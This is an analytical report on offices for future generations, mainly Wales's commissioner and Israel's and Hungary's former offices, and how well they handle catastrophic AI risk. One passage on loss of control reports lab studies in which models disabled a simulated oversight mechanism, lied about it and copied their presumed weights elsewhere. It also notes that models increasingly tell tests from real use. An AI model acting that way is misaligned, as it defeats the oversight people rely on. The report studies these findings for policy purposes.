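# Offices for future generations and catastrophic AI risk in government

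## What these offices are and what catastrophic AI risk asks of them

A future-generations office is a public body or post whose stated task is to protect the interests of people not yet born. Since 1993, more than a dozen countries, most of them European, have set up at least one. Most of these offices do little more than give advice, but a few have had stronger powers. Israel's commissioner could delay a bill, and Hungary's could take a case to court. The offices have worked mostly on the environment, and few have dealt with artificial intelligence or the chance that it causes a catastrophe.

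The best-known offices, in Israel, Hungary and Wales, were all set up outside the cabinet. Israel's belonged to the parliament, Hungary's parliament elected its ombudsman, and the Welsh commissioner stands outside the government. A cabinet minister for AI shares responsibility for the government's decisions, runs a department and can lose the job in a reshuffle, so the record of these offices applies to such a minister only by analogy.

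### Why elected governments neglect the future

The usual explanation is that representatives look after the people who can vote them in or out, as the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren argued in 1983 (quoted in Rose 2024, *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*). People not yet born cannot vote, although they will live with the results. Many democratic theorists hold that a decision should take account of the interests of everyone it affects (the "all-affected principle"). On that view, future people's lack of a say is a flaw in democracy itself. Short terms of office make it worse, because a government that pays for prevention now faces voters within four or five years and wins few votes for averting a disaster.

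Geography adds a separate problem. In *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2024, first published in 2018), Jones, O'Brien and Ryan point out that the country that reduces a global risk bears the cost, while the benefit spreads around the world. Suppose a safeguard costs one country 1 billion euros and spares the world an expected loss (probability multiplied by damage) of 50 billion. If the country has one per cent of the world's people and the damage would fall evenly, its own share of the benefit is half a billion, which is less than the safeguard costs. Every other country of that size is in the same position, so each has reason to wait for the others. If half of the people who benefit are not yet born, the share that goes to living voters falls to a quarter of a billion.

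The evidence for this argument about incentives is mostly indirect. Jones and colleagues suggest that Singapore, where one party has governed for half a century, suffers less from short-termism, which fits the electoral explanation. But they also credit Singapore's small size, lack of natural resources and sense of national insecurity, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of elections. Ordinary politics also takes some account of future people. After 2010, British politicians defended cuts in public spending by pointing to the debts that today's voters would leave behind.

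It is also unclear whether anyone can represent the unborn at all. They cannot choose a representative or dismiss one, and today's decisions partly determine which people will come to exist. Rose accepts that an office can only put forward a "construed" version of their interests, meaning somebody's best guess. Such an office therefore has no constituents who can defend it. Its authority comes from the parliament or government that created it, which can also withdraw that authority.

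### The offices and where they sit

An executive office is a post or unit inside the government, such as a minister or a unit under the prime minister. An arm's-length body gets its money from the government, but no minister runs it day to day. Other offices answer to parliament. Each office has a mandate, meaning the tasks and subjects that law or a letter of appointment gives it.

Any of these offices can be captured. Industry capture happens when an office comes to serve the firms it should oversee. Political capture happens when a government weakens or controls an office through appointments, mergers, budget cuts or vacancies. The older future-generations offices were more vulnerable to political capture, since few of them supervised an industry. A minister for AI is vulnerable to both, because the firms that build the most capable systems also know the most about them.

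The number of offices depends on the definition. Rose looked for bodies that have people in post, regular access to government or parliament, and a remit wider than a single policy area. He found 25 in the countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as free, of which 16 still existed. His count is generous in including sustainable-development councils whose founding documents give future people at least equal weight, but strict in leaving out Singapore's futures centre and Scotland's forum, both of which Jones and colleagues studied.

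Jones and colleagues summarised six bodies in a table, and some of their entries need correcting. They list the Welsh commissioner's recommendations as binding, but section 22 of the Welsh Act, as it stood in April 2024, requires a public body to take "all reasonable steps" to follow a recommendation unless it has good reason not to or decides on another course (*The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales*, 2024). For Israel they describe an effective veto over legislation, which Rose more exactly calls suspensive, meaning a power to delay. They also end Hungary's office in 2012. The independent ombudsman did disappear, but the post survives in weaker form as a deputy's job, and parliament gave its holder another six years in December 2022 (Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary, *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations*, 2022). The corrected table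 below also includes Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, which Jones and colleagues discuss separately.

| Office | Dates | Place in the state | Scope | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: Committee for the Future | 1993– | Standing committee of parliament | The future in general, including technology | Research, advice, replies to the government's reports on the future |
| United Kingdom: Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Reported to the government; no independence in law | Sustainable development | Advice, analysis of departments' plans |
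| Israel: Commissioner for Future Generations | 2001–2006 (Rose: 2005) | Organ of parliament | Twelve policy areas, including science and technology | Advice, initiating bills, delaying bills |
| Scotland: Futures Forum | 2005– | Company at arm's length from parliament | Chooses its own subjects | Research, public debate |
| Hungary: Ombudsman for Future Generations | 2008–2011 | Elected by parliament, independent of government | Right to a healthy environment | Investigating complaints, going to court, calling for a halt to harmful activity |
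| Hungary: Deputy Commissioner for Future Generations | 2012– | Deputy to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights | Reduced mandate | Mostly advice; reaches the government only through the Commissioner |
| Singapore: Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009– | Prime Minister's Office | Risk and futures | Research, advice, training for civil servants |
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | 2016– | Independent of government | Long-term effects of what public bodies do | Reviews, and recommendations that a body may decline for good reason |

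Only one of the six bodies that Jones and colleagues studied had explicitly considered global catastrophic or existential risk in its work. They do not name it, but the most likely candidates in their account are Israel's and Singapore's. The explanatory notes to Israel's law mentioned possible harm from genetic engineering and other technological developments, which they call the closest reference to existential risk in any of the six. Singapore's centre taught civil servants to look for "weak signals" of rare events with large effects. They also write that only Israel's office had a mandate covering technological risk, which seems inconsistent with their description of Finland's committee, whose duties include the effects of technology on society. However, a committee can study those effects without considering whether technology could kill a large part of the population. The study was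 published in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, so it does not cover what these offices have done about AI since.

### Catastrophic AI risk

Jones and colleagues use a common threshold for a global catastrophe: an event that kills about 10% of the world's population or does comparable damage. Existential risks, the worst kind, are those that could end civilisation or the human species. The global catastrophe threshold is too high for a minister who answers to one country, since a disaster could devastate that country and still fall far below it. Catastrophic AI risk here means the chance that AI, through misuse or loss of human control, causes deaths or damage on a national or global scale.

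Misuse means using AI to do deliberate harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on over 100 experts, includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons in this category. The evidence on cyberattacks is fairly solid. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, though it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon, but this does not show that the models would. It is also hard to assess how far the difficulty of getting materials still stops a novice.

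Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues say this requires systems that are capable of undermining control, have a propensity to do so, and run in a setting that gives them the opportunity. Laboratory studies have produced some of this behavior. Models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. Because researchers arranged these situations, the results show what models can do but not how often they would do it in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control, but they relied on evidence from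 before December 2025, and such judgments quickly become outdated. By July, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) stated more bluntly that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that cases of AI agents violating their instructions are accumulating.

### How it differs from climate change

Environmental problems shaped most of the existing offices, and AI resembles climate change in that when one country pays for safety, every country benefits. But greenhouse gases do much of their damage over decades, whereas an AI catastrophe might arrive within one or two terms of office. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held, there would be between eight and fifteen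 doublings during a five-year parliament, and two or three between an office's annual reports. The study measured programming ability, not danger, and Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress slows before 2030. Even so, a minister cannot assume that the problem can be left to a successor.

Timing also changes the argument for having an office at all. If the danger is that close, many of the people at risk are already voters, and the case for protecting them does not depend on the unborn. Two parts of the short-termism argument remain. Countries bear the costs of prevention while the benefits are global, and voters do not reward governments for preventing something they never see. An office for future generations may still help with both problems, but its name and founding purpose no longer make it the obvious choice for the job.

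Experts also disagree much more deeply about the probability. Climate scientists argue over how much warming will follow from a mechanism they agree on, whereas AI experts disagree about whether loss of control can happen at all. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency. In a statement that the United Nations (2026) published with the panel's report, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A finance ministry cannot turn that lack of proof into a percentage. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, so agreement between the two documents is weaker corroboration than it looks.

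Both groups describe what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, that evidence may come too late.

Companies hold much of the evidence that does exist. Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but a government that wants to know what an unreleased AI model can do has to ask the firm that built it, and developers have incentives to withhold important information. These firms are few and, for most governments, foreign, since companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The UN panel finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable ones. Even full access would not guarantee an accurate assessment, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and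 a dangerous ability can go undetected until after release.

### Four tests for an office

Jones and colleagues judged the six bodies by their impact on decisions, the public dialogue they encouraged and how long they lasted. They concede that "impact" is a vague measure. For AI, it helps to follow a warning from the first sign of danger to the decision and its aftermath, which gives four questions to ask of any office.

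1. **Does the office notice the risk?** Somebody needs the mandate, the skills and the access to look. Hungary's ombudsman had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental or nature conservation law, which suits a pollution case and is little help in reading the safety tests of an AI model.
2. **Does the warning reach those who decide?** Publishing a report is not enough if no minister has to deal with it. Rose found that only four of his 25 bodies had any instrument that could force the people they addressed to respond visibly.
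3. **Do those people weigh it against growth?** A growth target is a stated aim for output, investment or AI adoption that a minister has to meet. It comes as a number, and a warning usually comes as a paragraph. An office can pass this test even when the minister chooses growth, provided she has compared what the country stands to gain with what it might lose.
4. **Does the office survive giving it?** Age alone proves little, since an office can last for decades by never saying anything unwelcome. Finland's committee shows that a long life need not mean irrelevance: it has little formal power, yet Jones and colleagues credit it with real influence over parliament's agenda. The harder evidence is what happens to an office's budget, its appointments and its legal basis in the years after it has told a government something the government did not want to hear.

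## The Welsh commissioner, who can advise but not compel

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, and the commissioner's strategy for 2023 to 2030 includes AI. This makes the office a better test case for AI than its counterparts in Israel and Hungary, which could delay or stop decisions. Israel's office had closed and Hungary's had shrunk to a deputy's post long before governments took much interest in AI. The Welsh commissioner oversees a legal duty that falls on other public bodies.

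### The duty on public bodies

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies to carry out sustainable development, which means working to improve the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales. The Welsh Government's guide to the law, *Well-being of Future Generations Act essentials*, divides this duty into two parts. A body must first publish objectives designed to contribute as much as possible to each of seven national goals, then take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives.

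The seven goals are a prosperous Wales, a resilient Wales, a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales, a Wales of cohesive communities, a Wales of vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language, and a globally responsible Wales. Public bodies must work towards all of them, including those far from their usual business. None of the goals is about preventing a catastrophe, although a catastrophe would undo all of them.

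The Act also prescribes five "ways of working". Public bodies should look to the long term, prevent problems from arising or getting worse, integrate their objectives with those of other bodies, collaborate, and involve the people a decision affects. All five are meant to help meet today's needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs".

If this system covers catastrophic AI risk, it does so through prevention and the long term. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) describes prevention as action against "persistent problems such as poverty, health inequalities and climate change", all of which officials already measure. Prevention could equally include averting a disaster with no precedent, but public bodies are not used to looking for one.

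The Act applies to 55 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, and to 12 public services boards (partnerships of local public bodies) and many town and community councils. It does not cover government departments in London or private companies. The commissioner may advise a company that is helping Wales work towards its goals, but the company has no duty to follow the advice.

### What the commissioner can do

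Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner after consulting a committee of the Welsh Parliament, the Senedd. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, left in January 2023. Her successor, Derek Walker, serves until 2030, so a term lasts about seven years and runs past at least one election. Ministers can still choose someone who suits them. The news site Nation.Cymru called Walker "another Labour insider". Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, took over the government in May 2026 and now has to work with a commissioner its rivals chose.

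The commissioner's general duty is to promote sustainable development, in particular by acting as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. Part 3 of the Act provides four main instruments for this, which place different obligations on their recipients.

| Instrument | What it deals with | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice (section 19) | How a body can meet its objectives | Nothing |
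| Recommendation after a review (section 20) | A body's objectives and the steps it takes to meet them | Take all reasonable steps to follow it, unless it has good reason not to or chooses another course; publish a response |
| Recommendation to ministers (section 21) | The national goals, and the indicators that measure progress towards them | No duty to follow |
| Future Generations Report (section 23) | Improvements that public bodies should make | Ministers lay it before parliament; no duty to follow |

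The review is the strongest of the four. The commissioner chooses one or more public bodies and examines whether they take account of the long-term effects of their actions. He can require them to hand over relevant information, unless another law forbids it. He then publishes a report with any recommendations and sends a copy to ministers. Each body must publish a response, and if it declines a recommendation, it must give its reasons and say what, if anything, it will do instead.

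The commissioner's recommendations therefore differ in how far they bind public bodies. Section 22 of the Act is headed "Duty to follow recommendations", but that duty covers only recommendations made after a review, and a body can decline one if it decides it has a good reason. The duty to publish a response is worded more broadly and arguably extends to the commissioner's other recommendations. Ministers may also issue guidance on how other public bodies should respond, which those bodies must take into account. Part 3 contains no penalty for a body that gives poor reasons or no reasons.

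For AI, the power to demand information matters more than the power to recommend, but it applies only to public bodies. The commissioner could use it to ask the Welsh Government what it knows about an AI model it plans to use in hospitals, but not to ask the developer, which holds most of the evidence.

Reviews are also rare. Walker's main report of 2025 drew on two, and his office had another in 2026, *Section 20 Review – Project Ynni* ("ynni" is Welsh for energy). Most of what the commissioner tells public bodies comes as advice or in the main report, and they can reject it without having to show good reason.

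The law also gives the commissioner no specialist adviser on technology or security. His statutory advisers include the commissioners for children, older people and the Welsh language, the chief medical officer, a representative of the environmental regulator, and people from trade unions and business. Ministers can add others, so they could fill this gap without changing the law.

### What happened to the advice

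The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* contained 50 recommendations. In July 2026 Walker's office reported on the responses to them in *Cymru Can: The Long View*, a briefing for the new ministers. It said that 50 public bodies had replied, 89% of those covered. It classed 22% as adopted and 30% as accepted, with many more "accepted in principle", but it is unclear whether these are percentages of the 50 recommendations or of all the bodies' replies.

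Forty-six of the recommendations concerned the Welsh Government, which answered each one in its *Annex 1* (2026). It marked six of the first 37 as adopted, nine as accepted and nine as accepted in principle. It put off eleven for future consideration and called two "not applicable".

The government often described a recommendation as "adopted" when it was already doing something similar. When the commissioner asked for more public involvement in decisions, the government pointed to a duty that a 2021 law had placed on councils. When he asked for a green skills plan, it cited one from 2023. It also counted a commitment on health inequality as adopted, although the health secretary had announced it in March 2025, before the commissioner's report came out. These replies may be reasonable, but they make the share of recommendations adopted a poor measure of the commissioner's influence.

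The timing of the main report also weakens the replies. By law it has to appear at least a year before a Senedd election, so the government that answers it is nearing the end of its term. The replies came out about two months before the May 2026 election, and many left the matter to the next government. On river restoration, ministers accepted the recommendation but said it would be inappropriate to make long-term funding commitments that would bind their successors. Refusing to bind successors is a respectable democratic principle, but it is also the short-termism that the Act was supposed to correct. Walker asked the new government for an updated response by 1 November 2026.

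In the July briefing, the commissioner's office reported that 27 public bodies supported its recommendation to become accredited payers of the Real Living Wage (a voluntary rate above the legal minimum), 38% more than before the report. All the public services boards were assessing climate risks, up from about half. Thirty-two bodies had agreed to work out how much they spend on prevention, and the office had started work with five of them. In *A year of impact, powering change*, Walker credited his office's advocacy and practical help with raising the number of councils in a scheme for Welsh vegetables in schools from six to 18. All these figures come from the commissioner's own office, and some of the bodies might have acted without it. Still, they suggest that the commissioner is most effective when a step is cheap and well defined and he can help the body take it.

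The office can also claim a part in larger decisions. In June 2021 the Welsh Government paused all new road building, and Howe (2021), in *Welsh Government to Pause New Road Building*, presented this as a response to recommendations in her 2020 report. But ministers had their own reasons. Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, had earlier scrapped a relief road for the M4 motorway on grounds of cost as well as environment. The government also went ahead with a bypass at Llandeilo despite the pause. Howe wrote to the deputy minister for climate change to ask why, but she had no power to stop it.

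The Auditor General's 2025 report on the Act, *No Time to Lose*, was less positive about overall progress. According to AllSides' *Wales future generations commissioner warns unrecognisable future*, a summary of a BBC story, the audit office warned of a failure to achieve "system-wide change", and Walker said he was "frustrated at progress". In his own report, Walker blamed the corporate centres of public bodies for holding back change with conflicting processes, and found that bodies did not always use the objectives they had set. The second finding is a problem for the whole scheme because those objectives are what the commissioner reviews.

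Wales's national indicators were also mixed in 2025. Some environmental measures improved and some pay gaps narrowed, while poverty persisted and healthy life expectancy fell. These results are weak evidence of the Act's effects, because nobody knows how Wales would have done without it.

A review of the law now looks likely. Walker asked for one in 2025, but the outgoing government put off the decision. Plaid Cymru's manifesto promised a review to ensure that the Act delivers "meaningful, measurable change", and according to the commissioner, all parties had recommended one. The review could lead to stronger or weaker powers for the office. It would also be the obvious time to decide whether the Act should cover catastrophic risks.

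### AI in the commissioner's work

Walker's strategy, Cymru Can ("Wales Can"), has five missions. AI is an area of focus, alongside food, in the mission for a "well-being economy". According to Khub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), a summary of the approach on a platform for public servants, AI could improve healthcare, transport and education, and Wales should adopt it in a way that supports human rights, social well-being and fairness. The summary lists shortages of skills, infrastructure and data as problems, with almost one in five people in Wales lacking basic digital skills.

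All these concerns are about Wales as a user of AI. A country could have every skill it needs and treat everyone fairly, but still suffer an attack that AI made possible.

The main 2025 report made one recommendation specifically about AI. It asked the government to set up a commission on AI's impact "across public services, workforce planning, and digital infrastructure" and to set a national direction for ethical and responsible use. This was one of two recommendations ministers labelled "not applicable". They explained that they already had a Strategic AI Advisory Group and had written ethical guidelines for public bodies with the Workforce Partnership Council, which brings together government, employers and unions.

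The reply formally met a duty to explain but answered little of the request. The advisory group advises on how the public sector should adopt AI, which is a narrower task than an inquiry into AI's effects. According to the impact assessment discussed below, its members come from universities, unions, think tanks and companies, including Microsoft, which is building a large AI data centre in Newport. They serve in a personal capacity, and nothing suggests that they have skewed their advice. But the arrangement carries an obvious risk of industry capture, which an independent commission would have helped to check. Even so, the commission Walker wanted would have had no clear instruction to study loss of control or AI-assisted weapons.

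Later documents follow the same pattern. In the annual report for 2025-26, AI is a "critical focus" with its own three-page chapter, compared with five pages on food. In his foreword, Walker lists today's challenges as rising costs, division, strained public services, the loss of nature and climate damage. His message to the incoming government, *Wales must think 100 years ahead not 100 days*, urged ministers to protect people from future crises in food, energy, nature and public health. This list does not mention AI, though an attack with an engineered disease would be a public health crisis.

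The July briefing mentions AI once, in brackets with food. That means little, because the briefing deals with the Act itself and others in the series cover other ministers' portfolios. Its proposals for the national indicators, to which the commissioner may recommend changes, are more telling because he asked for a new indicator on food and diets but not one on AI.

Neither loss of control nor mass-casualty misuse appears in the 2025 recommendation, the list of future crises or the July briefing. The wording of the Act would allow the commissioner to raise both, since protecting future generations' ability to meet their needs surely includes discussing threats to their lives. But the office lacks expertise in these risks and has no instruction to look for them. An office with few priorities and many current problems to address will tend to leave such risks to somebody else.

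The next main report is due in 2029, four years after the last, which is a long gap given how fast AI is improving. Walker can give advice whenever he likes, but public bodies are expected to reply to him only once in a Senedd term.

### The Welsh Government's AI plan

The Welsh Government's *AI Plan for Wales*, drawn up in late 2025, sets out the government's own priorities. It has four "pillars": economic growth, education, equitable delivery, and "excellence and trust". Growth comes first both in that list and in the plan's vision statement. Ministers wanted to attract investment, help small firms adopt AI and make the most of two AI Growth Zones, areas where the UK government speeds up planning and access to electricity for data centres. They described a "data centre boom" and pointed out that one company, Vantage, had announced $12 billion of investment, most of it expected in Wales.

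The plan sets no numerical growth target and describes success as a thriving AI sector, more skilled jobs and more investment. The numbers come from the UK government, which expects 10 billion pounds of investment in the South Wales zone and at least 5,000 jobs there, including temporary ones. These figures would make it hard for a Welsh minister to present a slower build-out as a success.

The plan addresses the risks of biased algorithms, loss of privacy, unequal access, poor human oversight and harm to the environment. It also commits the government to a register of the AI systems that public bodies use. It does not cover loss of control or weapons. The closest it comes to a search for dangerous capabilities is "horizon scanning" for emerging ones, but the scanning is meant to help public services plan.

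Ministers took the Future Generations Act into account, at least on paper, writing that every decision on adopting AI must consider its effect on future generations. The accompanying impact assessment, *AI plan for Wales: integrated impact assessment*, covers the five ways of working under separate headings. Under "Prevention", officials wrote that Wales should be aware of AI's risks, and the example they gave was the need to collect data in both languages. They then warned that Wales "risks being left behind" and could miss out on funding. The rest of the section describes the investment that the Growth Zones would bring.

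So the harm officials set out to prevent was too little AI. Falling behind is a real harm, and a fair assessment would include it. But officials used a heading that the Act created to make government think about future damage to argue for growth, and they included nothing to weigh against it. They expected a cost-benefit analysis to follow, but it would cover the effect of moving money out of existing budgets.

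The commissioner's office sits on the AI Leadership Group for Wales, a group of public-sector representatives that helped to develop the plan. The assessment does not record how hard the office pressed for changes. Its stated concerns about AI were fairness, skills and services, all of which the plan covers. Catastrophic risk was not among them, so the office may not have raised it with ministers.

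Part of the reason for the gap is that, as the assessment notes, "AI policy is reserved to the UK government", so Wales cannot make its own law on it. Welsh ministers could not require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, nor could they stop its release. They have mostly tried to support the UK government's approach. In a February 2025 letter, later published by the Welsh Government (2026), a Welsh minister expressed to the UK technology secretary a strong wish for Wales to contribute to the UK's AI action plan. A later section covers how UK ministers combine promoting AI with guarding against it.

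This division of powers is a better excuse for the silence on regulating AI models than for the silence on preparing for their misuse. Wales runs its own health service, and if somebody used AI to help spread a dangerous disease, Welsh hospitals would treat the patients. A commissioner could ask a health board whether it had planned for such an outbreak, and the question would not touch any reserved power.

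### The call to pause data centres

Walker took his most forceful step on AI in November 2026, when he called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until the country has national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). He also wanted decisions on data centres to be in line with the Future Generations Act.

The scale of the proposals explains the timing. In 2024 Wales had 154 megawatts of data centre capacity. Five planned developments listed in Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026) would add about 1,450 megawatts, more than nine times as much. The South Wales Growth Zone alone could draw over a gigawatt by the early 2030s, equal to 13% of Wales's electricity capacity in 2024. Data centres also need water for cooling, and once running they employ few people for their size. Yet Welsh planning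 policy, unlike England's and Scotland's, did not explicitly mention them, so councils had little guidance on how to assess applications.

Public opposition was also growing. In October a Friends of the Earth petition, *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales*, called for a moratorium, citing electricity, water, extreme heat and air pollution. The countryside charity CPRW backed Walker after his call. Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, described the aim as a pause until the data centres' collective environmental impact could be fully assessed. The argument is sensible on its own terms, because a council that considers one application at a time can miss the combined effect of all of them on the grid and the water supply.

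Welsh ministers had already begun to intervene, though in single cases. In early September they issued a holding direction on a plan to replace a hospital park-and-ride site in east Cardiff with a data centre (Molloy, 2026, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*). In November, less than a day before the council's planning committee was due to meet, they "called in" an application for a huge data centre on the eastern side of the city, so that ministers would decide it instead of the council (Shipton, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). Both steps came before Walker's call, so it could not have prompted them.

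A general pause is a much bigger request, and Welsh ministers do not seem to have answered it publicly by early December. The call appears to be advice, which they would have no legal duty to follow. Earlier signs were not encouraging. When a member of the Senedd asked in January how Wales would cope with the data centres' water use, the minister's written answer referred the question to the Strategic AI Advisory Group, the same group that had made an independent commission "not applicable". The new government's Adam Price has said it is crucial that Wales benefits from hosting data centres. There is also pressure against a pause from outside Wales. When a Labour MP called for a moratorium in September, Andy Burnham replied that he "won't go as far as a moratorium" and argued that data centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium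 on data centres*).

The episode shows that a future-generations office will publicly challenge a growth policy over AI. It also shows that harms like those from a data centre prompt it to act. Residents can object to a data centre near them, engineers can estimate its power and water use in advance, and Welsh ministers control the planning decision. The risk that an AI system helps to build a weapon or escapes its operators' control is not tied to a site in Wales, involves no planning application and falls largely under the UK government's powers.

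Even as a side effect, the pause would reduce that risk slightly at most. A company that cannot build in Newport or Cardiff can build in another country and offer the same model to Welsh users over the internet. Approvals could also resume once Wales had guidance on energy, water and land, regardless of what the systems inside the buildings could do.

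## Israel and Hungary, where the office could delay or stop decisions

The Welsh commissioner could only ask ministers to pause new data centres. Israel's commissioner could delay a bill while he studied it, and Hungary's could ask a court to order a polluter to stop. Both offices lost these powers within about five years.

The usual lesson is that both offices had more power than politicians would tolerate. Jones and colleagues argue similarly that Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted so long because it has enough power to have an effect but not enough to provoke a serious challenge. The lesson fits Israel fairly well, but it fits Hungary less well because the same reform also abolished ombudsmen who had no special power to stop anyone.

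### Israel's right to be given time

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its commission in March 2001 by amending the law on its own procedures. The amendment began as a private bill by Yosef Lapid and five other members, not a government bill. The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, a brochure from the office's early years, includes a translation of the law and its explanatory notes. In the notes, the sponsors complained that politicians solve the problems their voters care about now and leave the rest to "another government or another Knesset".

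The sponsors wanted somebody to watch genetic engineering and other new technology, as well as soil and air pollution and harm to pension funds. They thought earlier scrutiny might have prevented the Millennium Bug, the flaw that left older software unable to handle the year 2000. So they were thinking about technology going wrong, but not about a disaster that kills large numbers of people.

The appointment rules limited the influence of party politics. A committee of three members of parliament and three academics had to propose at least two candidates, none of whom could have been active in a party during the previous two years. The Speaker then chose one with the approval of the Knesset's House Committee. The commissioner served for five years, and the Speaker could remove him only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious criminal conviction. The first and only commissioner was Shlomo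 Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee.

Shoham had the right to demand documents from any body that the State Comptroller, the national auditor, inspects, including ministries, local authorities and state enterprises. A minister could refuse if disclosure might endanger national security, foreign relations or public safety, but the body still had to hand over any part that carried no such risk. This exception would be a serious gap for AI. If a government knows that a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, a minister can easily class that knowledge as a security matter. The right would also not cover most private developers.

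He also had a guaranteed role in lawmaking. The Knesset's secretariat sent him every bill, and committees sent him the regulations they had to approve, except confidential ones. He told the Speaker which of these mattered for future generations, and the Speaker informed the committee chairs, who then had to invite him to their debates. When a bill went to the full parliament, its explanatory notes or an appendix included a summary of his opinion.

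Under this arrangement, warnings reached the people who were about to decide, which the Welsh commissioner cannot count on. Committees had to discuss the Israeli commissioner's reports and the full Knesset had to debate his annual report, but nobody had to explain why they had rejected his advice.

According to the brochure, the commission also had the authority to initiate bills, and Jones and colleagues include this among its powers. But Section 32 of the law, which lists the commissioner's tasks, does not include this authority. He could advise members of the Knesset, who could introduce bills themselves, and this is probably how he promoted bills on restoring the environment and protecting the Mediterranean coast.

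His strongest power came from section 34, which required committee chairs to agree the date of a debate with him and leave him "reasonable time" to collect data and prepare his opinion. In the English translation, the commissioner seems to decide how much time is reasonable.

The commissioner's right to advise also gave him bargaining power. For example, if a committee wanted to finish a bill on coastal building before the summer recess and the commissioner asked for three months to study erosion, the chair could wait or offer to change the bill in return for a quicker opinion. According to the brochure's flow chart, a bill could go forward without a formal opinion from the commissioner if he and the committee agreed on changes.

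Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights Ombudsman*, calls this an informal veto because the commissioner claimed the right to give an informed opinion even when the law required the Knesset to decide by a certain date. A long enough delay can stop a bill with a deadline from passing. For other bills his power was only suspensive, as Rose puts it, because a majority could still pass the bill once he had delivered his opinion.

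Shoham said he rarely used the power, though he had an interest in sounding restrained. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), a short history of the office, quotes him as saying that a commissioner who causes "uncomfortable delays" risks "drawing antagonism from all sides". When he did use the power, it was "implicitly and behind the scenes". Krajnyák writes that Shoham "did not hesitate" to maintain his strong bargaining position. Both accounts can be true, because a chair who expects a delay may offer changes before anyone asks for one. That also makes it impossible to count how often the power changed a bill.

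He worked mainly on environmental and planning issues, such as water shortages, sea pollution, the effects of free-trade agreements on air quality, and tunnels as a substitute for roads. He also sat on the steering committee for a new pension law. The brochure's only entry under science and technology is his support for a national council to advise the government on civilian research. That work concerned research planning rather than the dangers that the law's sponsors had described. His mandate covered technology, but that was evidently not enough to make technological risk a priority.

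### Why the Knesset let the office go

Shoham's term ended in 2006. The Knesset did not appoint a successor, and according to Krajnyák it abolished the commission in 2007. Teschner, writing for the Knesset's research centre in 2013 and quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, reported that the reasons were the cost of the office and members' feeling that it had "too much authority to interfere in their work".

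The complaint about cost is hard to assess. Krajnyák calls the cost high but gives no figure, and the law fixed neither a budget nor a number of staff. The commissioner's money was a separate item in the Knesset's budget, and the House Committee set the rules for his staff, so members who thought the office too expensive could have made it smaller. They may have decided that a smaller office was not worth having, but their choice to abolish it suggests that cost was not their only objection.

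The complaint about interference is more informative because one member of the Knesset explained it. The member thought the commissioner had failed to separate "providing facts and a spectrum of positions" from "determining morally what is good and what is bad", and that an outsider was therefore depriving elected members of their role. The member objected to moral judgement as much as to delay. Shoham could have provoked the same objection by telling members that a bill was wrong, even with no power over the timetable.

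The law made this conflict likely because it required the commissioner's opinions to rest purely on "professional considerations", and no professional method can settle how much a country owes to people who do not exist yet. An adviser on AI would have the same difficulty. She could present evidence about how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but whether the country should accept that risk for the sake of growth is a political judgement, and ministers may well resent her for making it.

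### Hungary's power to stop a polluter

Hungary's ombudsman for future generations was a separate office with its own legal powers. Civil society groups had campaigned for it, and László Sólyom, the first president of the Constitutional Court, drafted an early version of the law for one of them. Parliament created the post with support from across the political spectrum in 2007, when Sólyom was the country's president.

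Parliament elected the ombudsman for six years. Candidates had to be outstanding scholars or have at least ten years' practice in environmental law, as well as experience in enforcing it. According to Jones and colleagues, the law also excluded anyone who had held political office or belonged to a party in the previous four years, or who had a conflicting job or business interest. Sándor Fülöp held the post until it was abolished.

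Despite its title, the office existed to protect the right to a healthy environment, and the constitution of the time did not mention future generations. The law included them by requiring the ombudsman to assess how local governments' long-term plans would affect the quality of life of future generations.

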